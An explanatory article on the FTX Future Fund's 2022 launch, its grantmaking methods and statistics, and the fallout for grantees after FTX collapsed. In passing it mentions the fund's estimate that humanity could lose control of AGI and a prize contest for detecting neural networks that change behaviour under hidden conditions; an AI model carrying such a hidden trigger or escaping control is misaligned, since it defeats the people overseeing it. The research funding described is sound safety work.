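# The FTX Future Fund: what it set out to do in 2022, what it granted, and what followed the collapse

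## What did the Future Fund set out to do in February 2022?

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic programme that made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX, the company behind it, failed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, where customers traded digital coins and contracts on their future prices.

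Bankman-Fried presented the business as a way of giving. According to the Future Fund team's launch announcement, he set out at 20 to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as he could and giving all of it to charity. He worked as a trader, then founded FTX. Earning to give comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive today, so even a small cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh a great deal of good done now.

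The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm. The foundation had run other programs before it, including FTX Climate, which began in July 2021 and aimed to make FTX carbon-neutral by the end of that year, according to the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site). Most of the foundation's money came from Bankman-Fried. The launch announcement listed three other major donors: Caroline Ellison, who helped run his trading firm Alameda Research, Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer there. All four had made their money at FTX and Alameda.

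### The team and the money

Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, was the experienced grantmaker. According to the EA Forum's entry on him, he completed a philosophy doctorate at Rutgers and then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He next went to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of longtermist work, where he oversaw much of the research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. He joined the FTX Foundation in November 2021.

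Leopold Aschenbrenner had won a grant from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's programme for ambitious individuals. In Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund*, Cowen called him "a driving force" behind the new fund. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had helped to found effective altruism. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a philosopher and legal scholar, was the remaining member of the launch team. Avital Balwit joined later, and EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists her as the fifth person who ran it.

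These four planned to distribute "at least $100M" in 2022, and potentially a lot more if they found enough outstanding opportunities. In principle, they wrote, they could deploy up to $1 billion that year. That was the amount the donors could supply if there were enough projects to fund, but some coverage reported it as the size of the fund, as in Aaron S.'s headline, *FTX Announced 1 Billion Future Fund for Startup Projects*. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, calculated that $1 billion was 2.5 times what FTX had just raised from its own investors.

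Even the lower figure was a lot for such a small staff to distribute in ten months. It averaged $25 million per person.

A reader commenting on the launch post questioned whether the field needed more money. Open Philanthropy already worked on several of the same problems, and the reader's impression was that it had more money to deploy than projects to fund. If that was right, a second rich funder with the same tastes would add little. The team acknowledged that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that its background worldview was very similar. But it said that an open call, regranting and perhaps prizes might start projects that would not otherwise have happened, and that extra grantmaking capacity would probably help too. The case for the fund therefore depended less on its size than on whether its methods could find people and ideas that Open Philanthropy was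 missing.

The team was "particularly keen" on massively scalable projects, meaning ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Funding such projects is one way to place a lot of money with few staff. On the application form, the team asked every applicant how much money a year the project could plausibly use well at its maximum scale. CryptoPotato reported that the fund offered technology start-ups as a model, and quoted its advice that a project that would "probably fail" was acceptable if the upside was big enough. Venture capitalists think the same way, expecting most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest.

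### The areas of interest

The fund published ten areas of interest and a list of projects it hoped somebody would start. CryptoPotato counted more than 37 projects and described two as highly ambitious, one on "demographic decline" and one on alternative voting systems. The list was not exhaustive, and the areas were not ranked by priority. The team acknowledged that its members disagreed about how to rank them.

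The Future Fund's stated interest in artificial intelligence was its safe development. Much of this is the problem of alignment, which means getting highly capable systems to pursue what people actually want. The fund's ideas included AI-based cognitive aids, which are tools to help people think better, and prizes for progress on alignment. It also wanted prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, to include questions about how AI would develop. Readers soon proposed additions. One suggested paying Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and champions of intellectual competitions the salaries of top athletes to work on alignment for about a year. The proposer meant this to complement the fund's prizes, because the pay would not depend on results.

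Later in 2022, the Future Fund showed how seriously it took the danger by putting numbers on its beliefs. It gave a 20% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do all kinds of human intellectual work) would arrive by January 2043, and a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2100. It gave a 15% chance that, if AGI came, humanity would lose control of it with catastrophic results. It then offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of these estimates past a set threshold. For the 15% estimate, that meant moving it below 7% or above 35%, with larger prizes for larger shifts. It is unusual for a funder to offer to pay critics for changing its mind, and the wide thresholds suggest that the team was not very confident in its figures.

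**Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe.** The model project here was an early detection centre. Existing systems look mostly for known pathogens, so the Future Fund (2022) wanted a centre that would sequence all the genetic material in samples from wastewater or travellers. The aim was to detect dangerous unknown organisms earlier, leaving more time to respond.

**Epistemic institutions** are the means by which a society works out what is true. The forecaster Nuño Sempere collected the fund's ideas about forecasting in *Forecasting Newsletter* (Sempere, 2022). In one, skilled forecasters would take a hundred important charts from the statistics site Our World in Data and project each of them one, three, ten, thirty and a hundred years ahead, with probabilities attached. Another was a "superforecasting institute", where good forecasters could make forecasting a full-time career.

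**Values and reflective processes.** This area covered how people and societies form their values and how they might improve them. A reader proposed research into drugs and devices that sharpen thinking, and listed it under both this area and economic growth.

**Economic growth** was the odd one out, and readers noticed.

**Great power relations** covered the risk of conflict between the strongest states. Scott Alexander recommended the fund in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 214* and named nuclear war among the fund's causes.

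**Space governance** dealt with the rules for what people do beyond Earth. One entrant wanted research on how to keep factory farming out of future space colonies.

**Empowering exceptional people.** The fund hoped to help outstanding professionals, academics and students leave their current work for problems that affect the long-term future. It mentioned fellowships, teaching buyouts and start-up incubators. In reply to a reader's question, the team said individuals could apply directly.

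Effective altruism was itself one of the listed causes. Readers proposed opening shared offices for the movement in more cities and offering about 10,000 libraries free books from a list of about 30.

**Research that can help us improve** covered work that would make the fund and its peers better at their job. Suggestions included reviewing old grants to see how they had turned out.

The fund had no programme officer, the specialist who normally runs a foundation's work in a field, for any of these areas. The team chose this approach because it did not know how many good ideas each area held and wanted to explore before specialising. A fairly clear drawback was that four generalists would have to judge proposals on pathogens, space law and machine learning, or find somebody else to do it.

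### Bold and decisive tests

The Future Fund's stated goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". The team began with decentralised methods, in which outsiders supply the ideas and sometimes the judgment. These methods could produce a lot for little staff time, were quick to try, and might make up for the team's blind spots.

The open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March. Anyone could apply, as a charity or a company, for any amount and with as many proposals as they liked. The team promised to ask only for the information it needed and to answer quickly, and applicants understood the target to be 14 days. New organisations had to include a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The form also asked applicants for the most impressive thing they had done in their career. The fund received about 1,700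 applications.

Regranting delegated the choice of grants as well as the search for ideas. The Future Fund (2022) had invited 21 regrantors by launch day and planned to add more about a month later, partly through a public process. Each received a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, that expired after six months. The 21 budgets would total $5.25 million at $250,000 each and $42 million at $2 million each, so regranting could have been anywhere from a small to a large part of the year's giving.

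A regrantor found a project, dealt with the applicant and sent in a recommendation. The fund then screened it, mainly for possible harm, for conflicts of interest and for fit with its charitable purpose and tax status. If the recommendation passed, the fund paid. The fund largely left the regrantor to judge whether the grant was a good one. The one exception was that it was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, since it mainly wanted to fund new things.

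The team leaned towards regrantors who lacked easy access to money, and said the list would not be a "who's who" of the movement. It did not plan to publish the names. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grantmaking. Volume is much easier to measure than quality, especially within six months, and a budget that expires gives its holder a reason to spend it. The team acknowledged that the programme could cause problems and said it would limit them through careful selection, guidance and screening.

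The project ideas competition was smaller. For one week, until 7 March, the fund offered $5,000 for any idea it liked enough to add to its public list, with more for exceptional entries and partial prizes for refinements. Sempere thought a week was too short.

The fund had only rough plans for two further methods. It hoped to launch large prizes for specific results later in the year. It also considered recruiting founders for the projects it wanted, through workshops, headhunting or incubating projects in-house, and thought this might become its main focus for 2022. Recruiting founders would have required the team to decide first which few projects deserved the effort.

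If the methods worked, the team would continue or expand them. If bold experiments failed, it hoped to come away with a "strong conviction" that it should try something entirely different. If the decentralised methods in particular failed, it would probably move towards projects that the fund led itself. This is a sensible plan for learning, but the announcement set no measure of success for any of the methods, such as how many good grants, or how good, would make a test "decisive". The value of many longtermist projects also takes years to show.

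### Doubts at the launch

One commenter liked the format but worried that a small team judging many short proposals quickly might rely on reputation, and favour people at elite British and American institutions or at known effective altruist organisations. The commenter granted that some of this bias could be rational, but argued that money does less good where there is already plenty of it, and that applicants who think a process unfair may not apply again. The team did not reply in the thread. Its regranting rules favoured newcomers, but the question about an applicant's most impressive achievement probably made the problem worse.

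A reader pointed out that effective altruists had generally preferred working on specific existential risks to working on economic growth, and asked how the two compared. The team replied that it had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats. It still thought the growth projects were good from a longtermist point of view and wanted to see what people would propose, so it seems to have been more curious about growth than committed to it.

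Others asked why the fund spoke only of humanity. The team answered that non-human sentient beings also matter morally, but that the course of human civilisation was the main thing it could influence to benefit both humans and other sentient beings. It would fund animal welfare only if there was a good case that doing so was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

Sempere hoped the fund would favor small, nimble forecasting projects over established ones, but wondered whether it would have the taste to pick them out "while moving so much money, so fast". He also noted that anyone spending on this scale would shape the whole forecasting community.

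The most practical problem came from universities, whose research offices cannot register a sponsor without its legal name, address and proof of charitable status. Staff at several University of California campuses had to ask for these in public comments, and an administrator at Santa Cruz asked twice, months apart. The team supplied a postal address in Berkeley, but Beckstead explained in the thread under the Future Fund (2022) announcement that the money might come from FTX Foundation Inc., from a board member's donor-advised fund (a charitable account that a sponsoring charity holds and the donor directs), or from some other entity if the grant was really an investment.

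At Irvine this conflicted with another of the fund's rules. Universities add an overhead charge to research grants, and the fund, following Open Philanthropy, capped it at 10% of direct costs. Irvine was willing to accept the cap only from a sponsor with proof of tax-exempt status, and its staff had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's. Without that proof, Irvine could apply only at its full federal rate, which the cap did not allow.

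## What did it fund, and how well did its methods work?

By mid-June 2022, less than four months after its launch, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, already more than the $100 million minimum it had planned for the whole year. These figures come from the Future Fund's June 2022 update, in which the team also assessed each of its own funding methods. Most of the projects had hardly begun, so the team could only judge how the process had gone and how promising the grants looked, and its assessments can't show what the money achieved.

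### Where the money went

| Method | Grants | Total | Average grant | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 55% |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 23% |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | $380,000–390,000 | 20% |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | |

More than half the money went through staff-led grants, in which the team heard of a project, thought it was a good idea and paid for it, as most foundations do. The team said these grants did not test a scalable funding model, and that other funders would largely have paid for the best of them anyway. Most of the spending in a year meant for "bold and decisive tests" therefore tested nothing new, and much of it may not have changed which projects went ahead.

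The largest grant, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, is a partial exception because the team called it another experiment in regranting, this time through an organisation. Longview, which advises donors and makes its own grants, was to pass the money on to work on nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research and other longtermist causes. Excluding this grant, the staff-led grants still came to $58 million, about as much as regranting and the open call combined.

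The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its student groups, received about $14 million. HelixNano, a biotechnology start-up, received a $10 million investment for early trials of a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for talented high-school students.

Two of the fund's own people, Beckstead and MacAskill, had ties to its two biggest recipients, Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that Longview's website listed both men as advisers. Both were also trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to The New York Times, MacAskill chaired its British board and Beckstead its American one. The two grants made up 22% of the fund's giving by June. Any longtermist funder would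 have considered both organisations, and the ties don't make the grants bad. But the team did not mention the ties in its update or explain who had approved the money. The FTX Foundation's board could not provide an outside check because its members, Ellison, Wang and Singh, were all FTX or Alameda executives and donors to the foundation.

Large grants dominated in general. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more took $109 million, or 83% of the total, while the 119 grants below $50,000 shared about $2 million. This also shaped the division by area:

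| Area | Grants | Total | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 23% | 26% |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 11% | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 29% | 15% |
| Other | 17 | $16 million | 6% | 12% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million | 7% | 8% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8 million | 8% | 6% |
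| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million | 3% | 5% |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3 million | 5% | 2% |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2 million | 2% | 2% |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1 million | 2% | 1% |
| Space governance | 7 | under $1 million | 3% | under 1% |

AI received more grants than any other area but only 15% of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, against $1 million for biorisk. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, many of which paid one person to study or do research for a while. More than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 each, most of them in AI safety, paid university students for summer work. The fund's staff found one AI grant themselves, worth $5 million.

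The biggest AI grant the team named was $5 million to Ought, a research organisation, for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. Ought's work was meant to help people supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their reasoning as well as the final answers. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on alignment. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform humans. A $50,000 grant paid for prizes in a contest to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain hidden conditions.

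### The open call

The fund received over 1,700 applications and accepted 69 of them, or 4%. One EA Forum reader found the high rejection rate useful to know when people were worried that the fund was careless. Another replied that such rates depend heavily on who applies, and that Walmart in Washington had reportedly rejected 97.4% of its applicants in 2014. The team's account gives this reply some support, since it said that a large majority of applications had little to do with the fund's goals and were quick to reject.

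A first reviewer scored each application out of 10, and around 60 of the 69 grants went to applications that scored 6 or more. About 20% of applications (roughly 340) scored that high, and the fund accepted 18% of them, or about 61. About 43% (roughly 730) scored at least 4, and the fund accepted 9% of those, or about 66. This suggests that perhaps five grants went to the 390 or so applications that scored at least 4 but less than 6, and perhaps three to the nearly 1,000 that scored lower, though these small numbers could be off because the percentages are rounded.

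An applicant who failed to impress the first reviewer therefore had almost no chance. Either the first reviewers judged well or the later ones deferred to them, and the figures fit both explanations. Beckstead wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022) that two people had reviewed every application, and that two or more specialists had also read most of the accepted ones. This partly made up for the team's lack of programme officers.

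The team's main disappointment was that it attracted few founders from neighbouring circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Most of the applications that interested the team came from people already working in its areas or in the effective altruism community.

A commenter under the update thought the call had been too short to show much about this. Someone outside effective altruism with a full-time job would have had only three weeks to hear of the fund, think of a project and write a fundable proposal. Another reader had ties to the movement, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and was busy applying for a different fellowship, yet only heard of the Future Fund in mid-April, weeks after the call closed. The objection seems right to me for founders who didn't yet have a project, though three weeks was enough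 to find out who had a proposal nearly ready.

The team had also asked for massively scalable projects, meaning ones that would start small and grow once they showed results. Instead it received very large funding requests, some for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The team may have encouraged this by asking every applicant, on the application form, how much money they could use at their largest scale.

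The team took about twice as long to review applications as it had hoped. It decided most cases within roughly two weeks, but about 12% (around 200 applications) took longer, and it spent much of its time debating borderline proposals. The team estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as reviewing applications did.

The call worked best in biosecurity, which accounted for 16 of the 69 grants and nearly half the money. SecureBio received $1.2 million to hire staff for work on screening DNA orders, early warning of outbreaks and better protective equipment. Justin Mares got $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses. The team thought its published list of project ideas had played a major role in shaping Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of experts in many fields, and a project to forecast Our World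 in Data's charts. The team judged that the call had gone "somewhat worse than expected" but had still been a reasonable use of time and money. It had no plans to run another in the next few months.

The fund rejected more than 1,600 applicants, nearly all without giving reasons. One commenter, who advised the leaders of effective altruist projects, said this was damaging established organisations, whose supporters wanted to know what the rejection meant. Beckstead replied that good feedback would take too much of the team's time, and that a badly worded explanation could lead to public attacks or threats of lawsuits. A former interviewer at TripleByte, a company that assessed programmers, answered that it had sent every candidate feedback by ticking boxes that added prewritten paragraphs to an email, which took an extra 30 seconds per person. At that rate, the fund could have sent feedback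 to all its rejected applicants in about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Beckstead had already said he found TripleByte's model interesting and might consider something like it for a future call.

### Regranting

Regranting was the team's favourite method. The pilot began with about 20 people, and in early April the fund expanded it to more than 100 regrantors and more than 50 grant recommenders, assigning people to programmes partly at random. Regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund set aside more than $100 million in total for them to use by the end of September.

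The team's best example of the method was a grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read a paper by Leach on the Biological Weapons Convention, thought it promising and offered funding for full-time work on biosecurity policy. Leach had to respond soon to a job offer from a law firm. The regrantor recommended the grant, and the fund screened it for possible harm and approved it within 24 hours. Leach turned down the firm and took $175,000 to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If the fund had taken three months to decide, Leach would probably have joined the firm.

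Most approvals took less than 72 hours. The team spent less than half as much time per dollar as it had on the open call, but it counted only its own time, so some of the saving came from moving work to regrantors, whom the fund also paid. The team said it would not have known about most of the projects without the regrantors.

The team estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants it would probably have been happy to make even without deferring much to the regrantor, and took this as a sign that regrantors were not wasting money. By the same estimate, only about $6 million of the $31 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgment over the team's own. Regrantors seem to have been most useful for finding people the team had never heard of but would have liked anyway. They did less to correct the team's taste, though that had been one of the hopes for the programme.

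Regrantors were also slow to spend. By mid-June they had used less than a third of the money set aside, though a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. More than half had made no grants, despite expiring budgets and pay linked to volume, which might have encouraged careless spending. The money was also concentrated in large grants, with 11 regrants of $500,000 or more accounting for $23 million.

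The fund kept the regrantors' names private, and readers debated whether it should. One wanted a list arranged by subject so that people with projects would know whom to approach. Others replied that regrantors would get too many requests, and that applicants could study a regrantor's writings and tailor proposals to them. One of these commenters said regrantors would start to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, and that a former grantmaker had left the work partly for this reason. The same commenter acknowledged that secrecy had risks, including nepotism and weak accountability, but pointed out that the open call had balanced them by giving strangers a way to apply. That call had since closed, so a person with a good project and no connections had no obvious way to reach most of the $100 million. Manifund, a later regranting programme that credits the Future Fund with pioneering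 the model, publishes each regrantor's name and reasons so that outsiders can judge the decisions.

Another reader suggested that the fund check whether its choices were good by returning after a few years to applicants who had scored just above and just below the funding cut-off, and comparing how they had done. Since the two groups would have been nearly equal at the start, any later gap between them would mostly be due to the money. The fund had also selected regrantors partly by chance, which it could use to see which kinds of grantmaker chose better. The team planned a systematic review of regranting after the trial ended that autumn, but none seems to have appeared before the team resigned on 10 November.

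### The worry about free spending

During the spring, many people in effective altruism began to worry that the movement was spending too freely, and some blamed FTX's money. Beckstead replied on 10 May that concerns about fast spending and weak oversight were important and reasonable, but that it was wrong to imagine the fund's procedure was roughly "YOLO #sendit", internet slang for acting without a second thought.

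He explained that a staff member or regrantor recommended a typical grant, and a staff member screened it for warning signs. Where necessary, others reviewed legal risks, publicity, effects on the community and interference with other funders' work, and technical experts gave their views. Another staff member then had to endorse the grant before somebody else gave independent final approval. The small team could handle so much money because it relied on its regrantors, more than a dozen outside advisers and a lot of help from Open Philanthropy.

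Beckstead also wrote that the FTX Foundation had not funded much community building, and that what it had funded was very recent. Five weeks later, effective altruism was the fund's largest area by dollar amount. Both statements can be true if the big grants came late, but anyone reassured by his remark had reason to reconsider.

Readers had trouble judging this because the fund had not yet published most of its grants. One asked whether the team made rough cost-benefit estimates for each grant and would share them. Beckstead said it made them for only a minority of decisions, usually when the team disagreed about a large grant or about funding an area at all. In other cases he relied more on whether the project addressed a key problem, how concrete its plans were and how fast its budget could sensibly grow. His account is fairly convincing evidence that somebody checked grants for harm,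 but much weaker evidence that the grants were worth the money.

One commenter compared the fund with Fast Grants, a programme of quick grants for science, and argued that a loose process was less risky for Fast Grants. Fast Grants was a small addition to a system in which the US National Institutes of Health spent more than $40 billion a year, while the FTX Foundation was about to become the largest funder in its field. Another commenter asked whether putting "FTX" in the fund's name had been a mistake, since a scandal at the company could then hurt effective altruism, but nobody from the fund answered.

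### The AI Worldview Prize and the last total

In the same discussion, Beckstead said the team had thought about publishing some of the numbers behind its decisions and paying for analysis that changed them. In September it did both with the AI Worldview Prize, a contest over its AGI estimates. Beckstead called the contest an experiment and said the team had picked something it could explain and judge "relatively cleanly". He also agreed with a reader that entrants should treat the probabilities roughly as the betting odds of an observer outside this world, since nobody inside it would expect to collect winnings after a catastrophe. The prize tested a new method, which most of the fund's spending did not, although entrants had to persuade a funder that already held firm views on the subject.

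The fund's last published total was over $160 million committed as of 1 September 2022. Kahn gave this as the total for the whole fund, but ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) described it as the staff's commitments alone and added over $50 million from regrantors. The June figures fit the $160 million total well, because the $132 million already granted and the $25 million then close to approval come to $157 million. A total of over $210 million is still possible, but the fund would have had to commit money faster over the summer.

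The fund had not necessarily paid what it had committed. Some grants were for "up to" an amount, and one, to the Federation of American Scientists for work on immigration and AI policy, covered three years. The public list was not a reliable record of payments either. The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, but Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, told Kahn that the trustees had turned the offer down after their own checks and that the organisation never received any money. A commenter under the launch announcement asked about a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. The fund's website had still listed the grant on 31 August.

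## What happened to the team, the grantees and the projects after November 2022?

FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after a damaging news report. On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token created by FTX. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price fell, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and by 8 November FTX had stopped paying them. Binance offered to buy FTX that day but backed out the next.

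A rush of withdrawals can ruin a sound bank, because a bank lends out most of what its customers deposit. MacAskill told Greenberg (2024), in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, that this shouldn't happen to an exchange, and that Bankman-Fried had been assuring people on Twitter that FTX did not work like a bank. Once FTX failed to meet withdrawals, it looked very likely that somebody had misused customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty, so all four major donors in the fund's launch announcement now have fraud convictions.

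The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) dates the resignation letter to the day of the filing, but Reynolds's article was already online early that Friday morning, New York time.

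In the letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded the work. They did not yet know what had gone wrong, but they condemned any deception there might have been by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms". They expected the fund to fail to honour many of its committed grants. They did not list the affected grants or give a total, and they did not advise grantees who had already been paid on whether to keep spending the money.

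Aschenbrenner went to OpenAI and then founded a hedge fund, worth $1.5 billion according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. Balwit joined Anthropic, and Ramakrishnan became a law professor at Yale. Beckstead co-founded the Secure AI Project, an AI policy group. MacAskill turned to research on how to govern a world that AI is changing very fast.

### Promised and unpaid

The fund appears to have paid roughly half of what it committed, but the available figures don't allow a more precise estimate. No reliable figure exists for the unpaid amount. The best estimate, about $90 million, comes from a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. Subtracting that from the two published totals for the fund's commitments, $160 million and $210 million, leaves about $70 million (44%) or $120 million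 (57%) paid. Both totals date from around the start of September, and the fund may well have promised more before it closed.

Press accounts often describe money the fund had promised as money it had paid. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that the fund gave away more than $160 million, but that is the amount it had committed.

Korbinian Kettnaker was one of the grantees whose money had not arrived by November. He had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, with a Future Fund grant of $158,000 to cover his fees and living costs, and he expected the money in time for his first bill. He told Howcroft that when he saw the news about FTX, he did not realise at first that it affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold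 his place for the rest of the year, and left on 1 February.

Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university projects. These figures cover announced grants, so they can't be used to tell how many people ended up in Kettnaker's position.

Organisations had the same problem on a larger scale. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, legally housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, the fund's two biggest recipients. Some Effective Ventures projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not sent, and the charities had counted on millions more over the following years.

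Grantees that had already been paid had to plan for the possibility that the FTX estate would ask for the money back. 1Day Sooner, which works on pandemic preparedness and vaccines, received $350,000 in August and spent none of it after the collapse. A spokesperson told Bloomberg News that an earlier $25,000, already spent, had come from North Dimension, one of the more than 130 bankrupt FTX entities.

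### Replacement money

Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to step in, but its own available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced a pause on most new longtermist funding, with exceptions for urgent grants that were very likely to be good enough. It kept its existing promises and lifted the pause at the end of January 2023.

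Open Philanthropy also opened a programme for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse, and took advice from the fund's former team. The programme, described in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, was open to grantees who had not received some or all of their money, or who had received it and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. They had to work on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist community. The application form was short, and one applicant reported that its instructions were to attach the old proposal and write nothing new.

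Open Philanthropy judged applications by its normal standard, which it was raising at the time, though it gave some weight to keeping projects stable. It warned that it might reject a sizeable share of them.

It also turned down a reader's suggestion that it promise to cover grantees if the FTX estate made them repay. Another reader explained that such a promise could backfire by giving the estate a reason to sue grantees who otherwise had too little money to be worth suing.

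Berger listed the programme among the year's work but gave no total, so it is hard to tell how much of the $90 million the programme replaced.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubled the fund's budgets for rapid grants. About 20 volunteers could then recommend grants from a combined pot of roughly $10 million, up from an initial $4 million, according to the fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. Only charities and projects hosted by charities could apply, which ruled out most of the individuals the Future Fund had backed. A commenter under *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* understood that much of the extra money was brought forward from the next regular round, which would mean that much of it was not new funding. Even if all $10 million had gone to Future Fund grantees, it would have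 covered only a ninth of the estimated loss.

Nonlinear (2022), a small effective altruist organisation, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 each to people who needed to pay the rent. The form took under ten minutes to fill in. The money came from Nonlinear's staff and other donors, and none of it from FTX.

These offers probably kept a good number of projects going, but they did not replace the fund. In its review of 2023, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still described "a sizable funding gap" in pandemic prevention and AI risk.

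### What the fund's leaders knew about Bankman-Fried

There is fairly good evidence that the fund's leaders did not know about the fraud, but much weaker evidence that they vetted their donor properly.

Beckstead and MacAskill were both trustees of Effective Ventures, which hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published that conclusion but kept the details private, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. A commenter under MacAskill (2024), *Personal reflections on FTX*, pointed out a separate reason to believe it. Several former FTX insiders were cooperating with prosecutors and could expect lighter sentences for each additional person they helped to convict, so they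 had a strong incentive to report any involvement by the fund's staff.

In April 2018, before FTX existed, four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried. In the planning document for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers. They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. TIME reported that Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda, and others took their concerns about his character to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. According to TIME, they said he lied, ignored ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* had already reported part of the story in the week after the bankruptcy.

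Nobody in TIME's account claimed to have warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019.

Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill had sided with Bankman-Fried and had more or less threatened Mac Aulay. MacAskill told Greenberg that he had taken no side, had mostly been in touch with the people who left, and had come away thinking Alameda might fall apart. He did not remember threatening anyone and recalled the argument being about something else. He said he had since spoken to the person concerned, who didn't think he had meant to intimidate them.

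MacAskill also said that the people who had left were no longer raising the alarm by 2022. Alameda and FTX were thriving, leading venture capital firms had invested, and many of those who had left had decided either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One kept most of his life savings on FTX. An investor closely involved in the dispute wrote to congratulate Beckstead on his new job. This is MacAskill's own recollection and it suits him, but the person who kept his savings on FTX stood to lose them if he was wrong to trust it.

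Looking back over 2022, MacAskill could find only a few signs that something was wrong. Partway through the year Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than planned, though still around $100 million over the next year. In September the writer Michael Lewis mentioned to MacAskill that FTX was trying to raise money in the Middle East. MacAskill found this odd enough to ask Singh whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

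Beckstead has said much less. He declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing the investigation then under way. MacAskill gave the same reason for his long silence. He wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that he had a blog post ready by March 2023, and that Mintz told him it might resign if he published it, because his statements could influence other witnesses.

Commenters under MacAskill's post disagreed about how serious the 2018 warnings were. One thought they already came close to describing fraud. Colleagues had written that Bankman-Fried would lie to investors, and a former employee said he kept all the firm's money in one pool. Another commenter replied that Alameda was trading its own money at the time, so a single pool was normal, and that the poor records looked more like incompetence. *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, by an early Alameda employee, added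 that people who quit before FTX was founded could not have known first-hand how it would treat Alameda.

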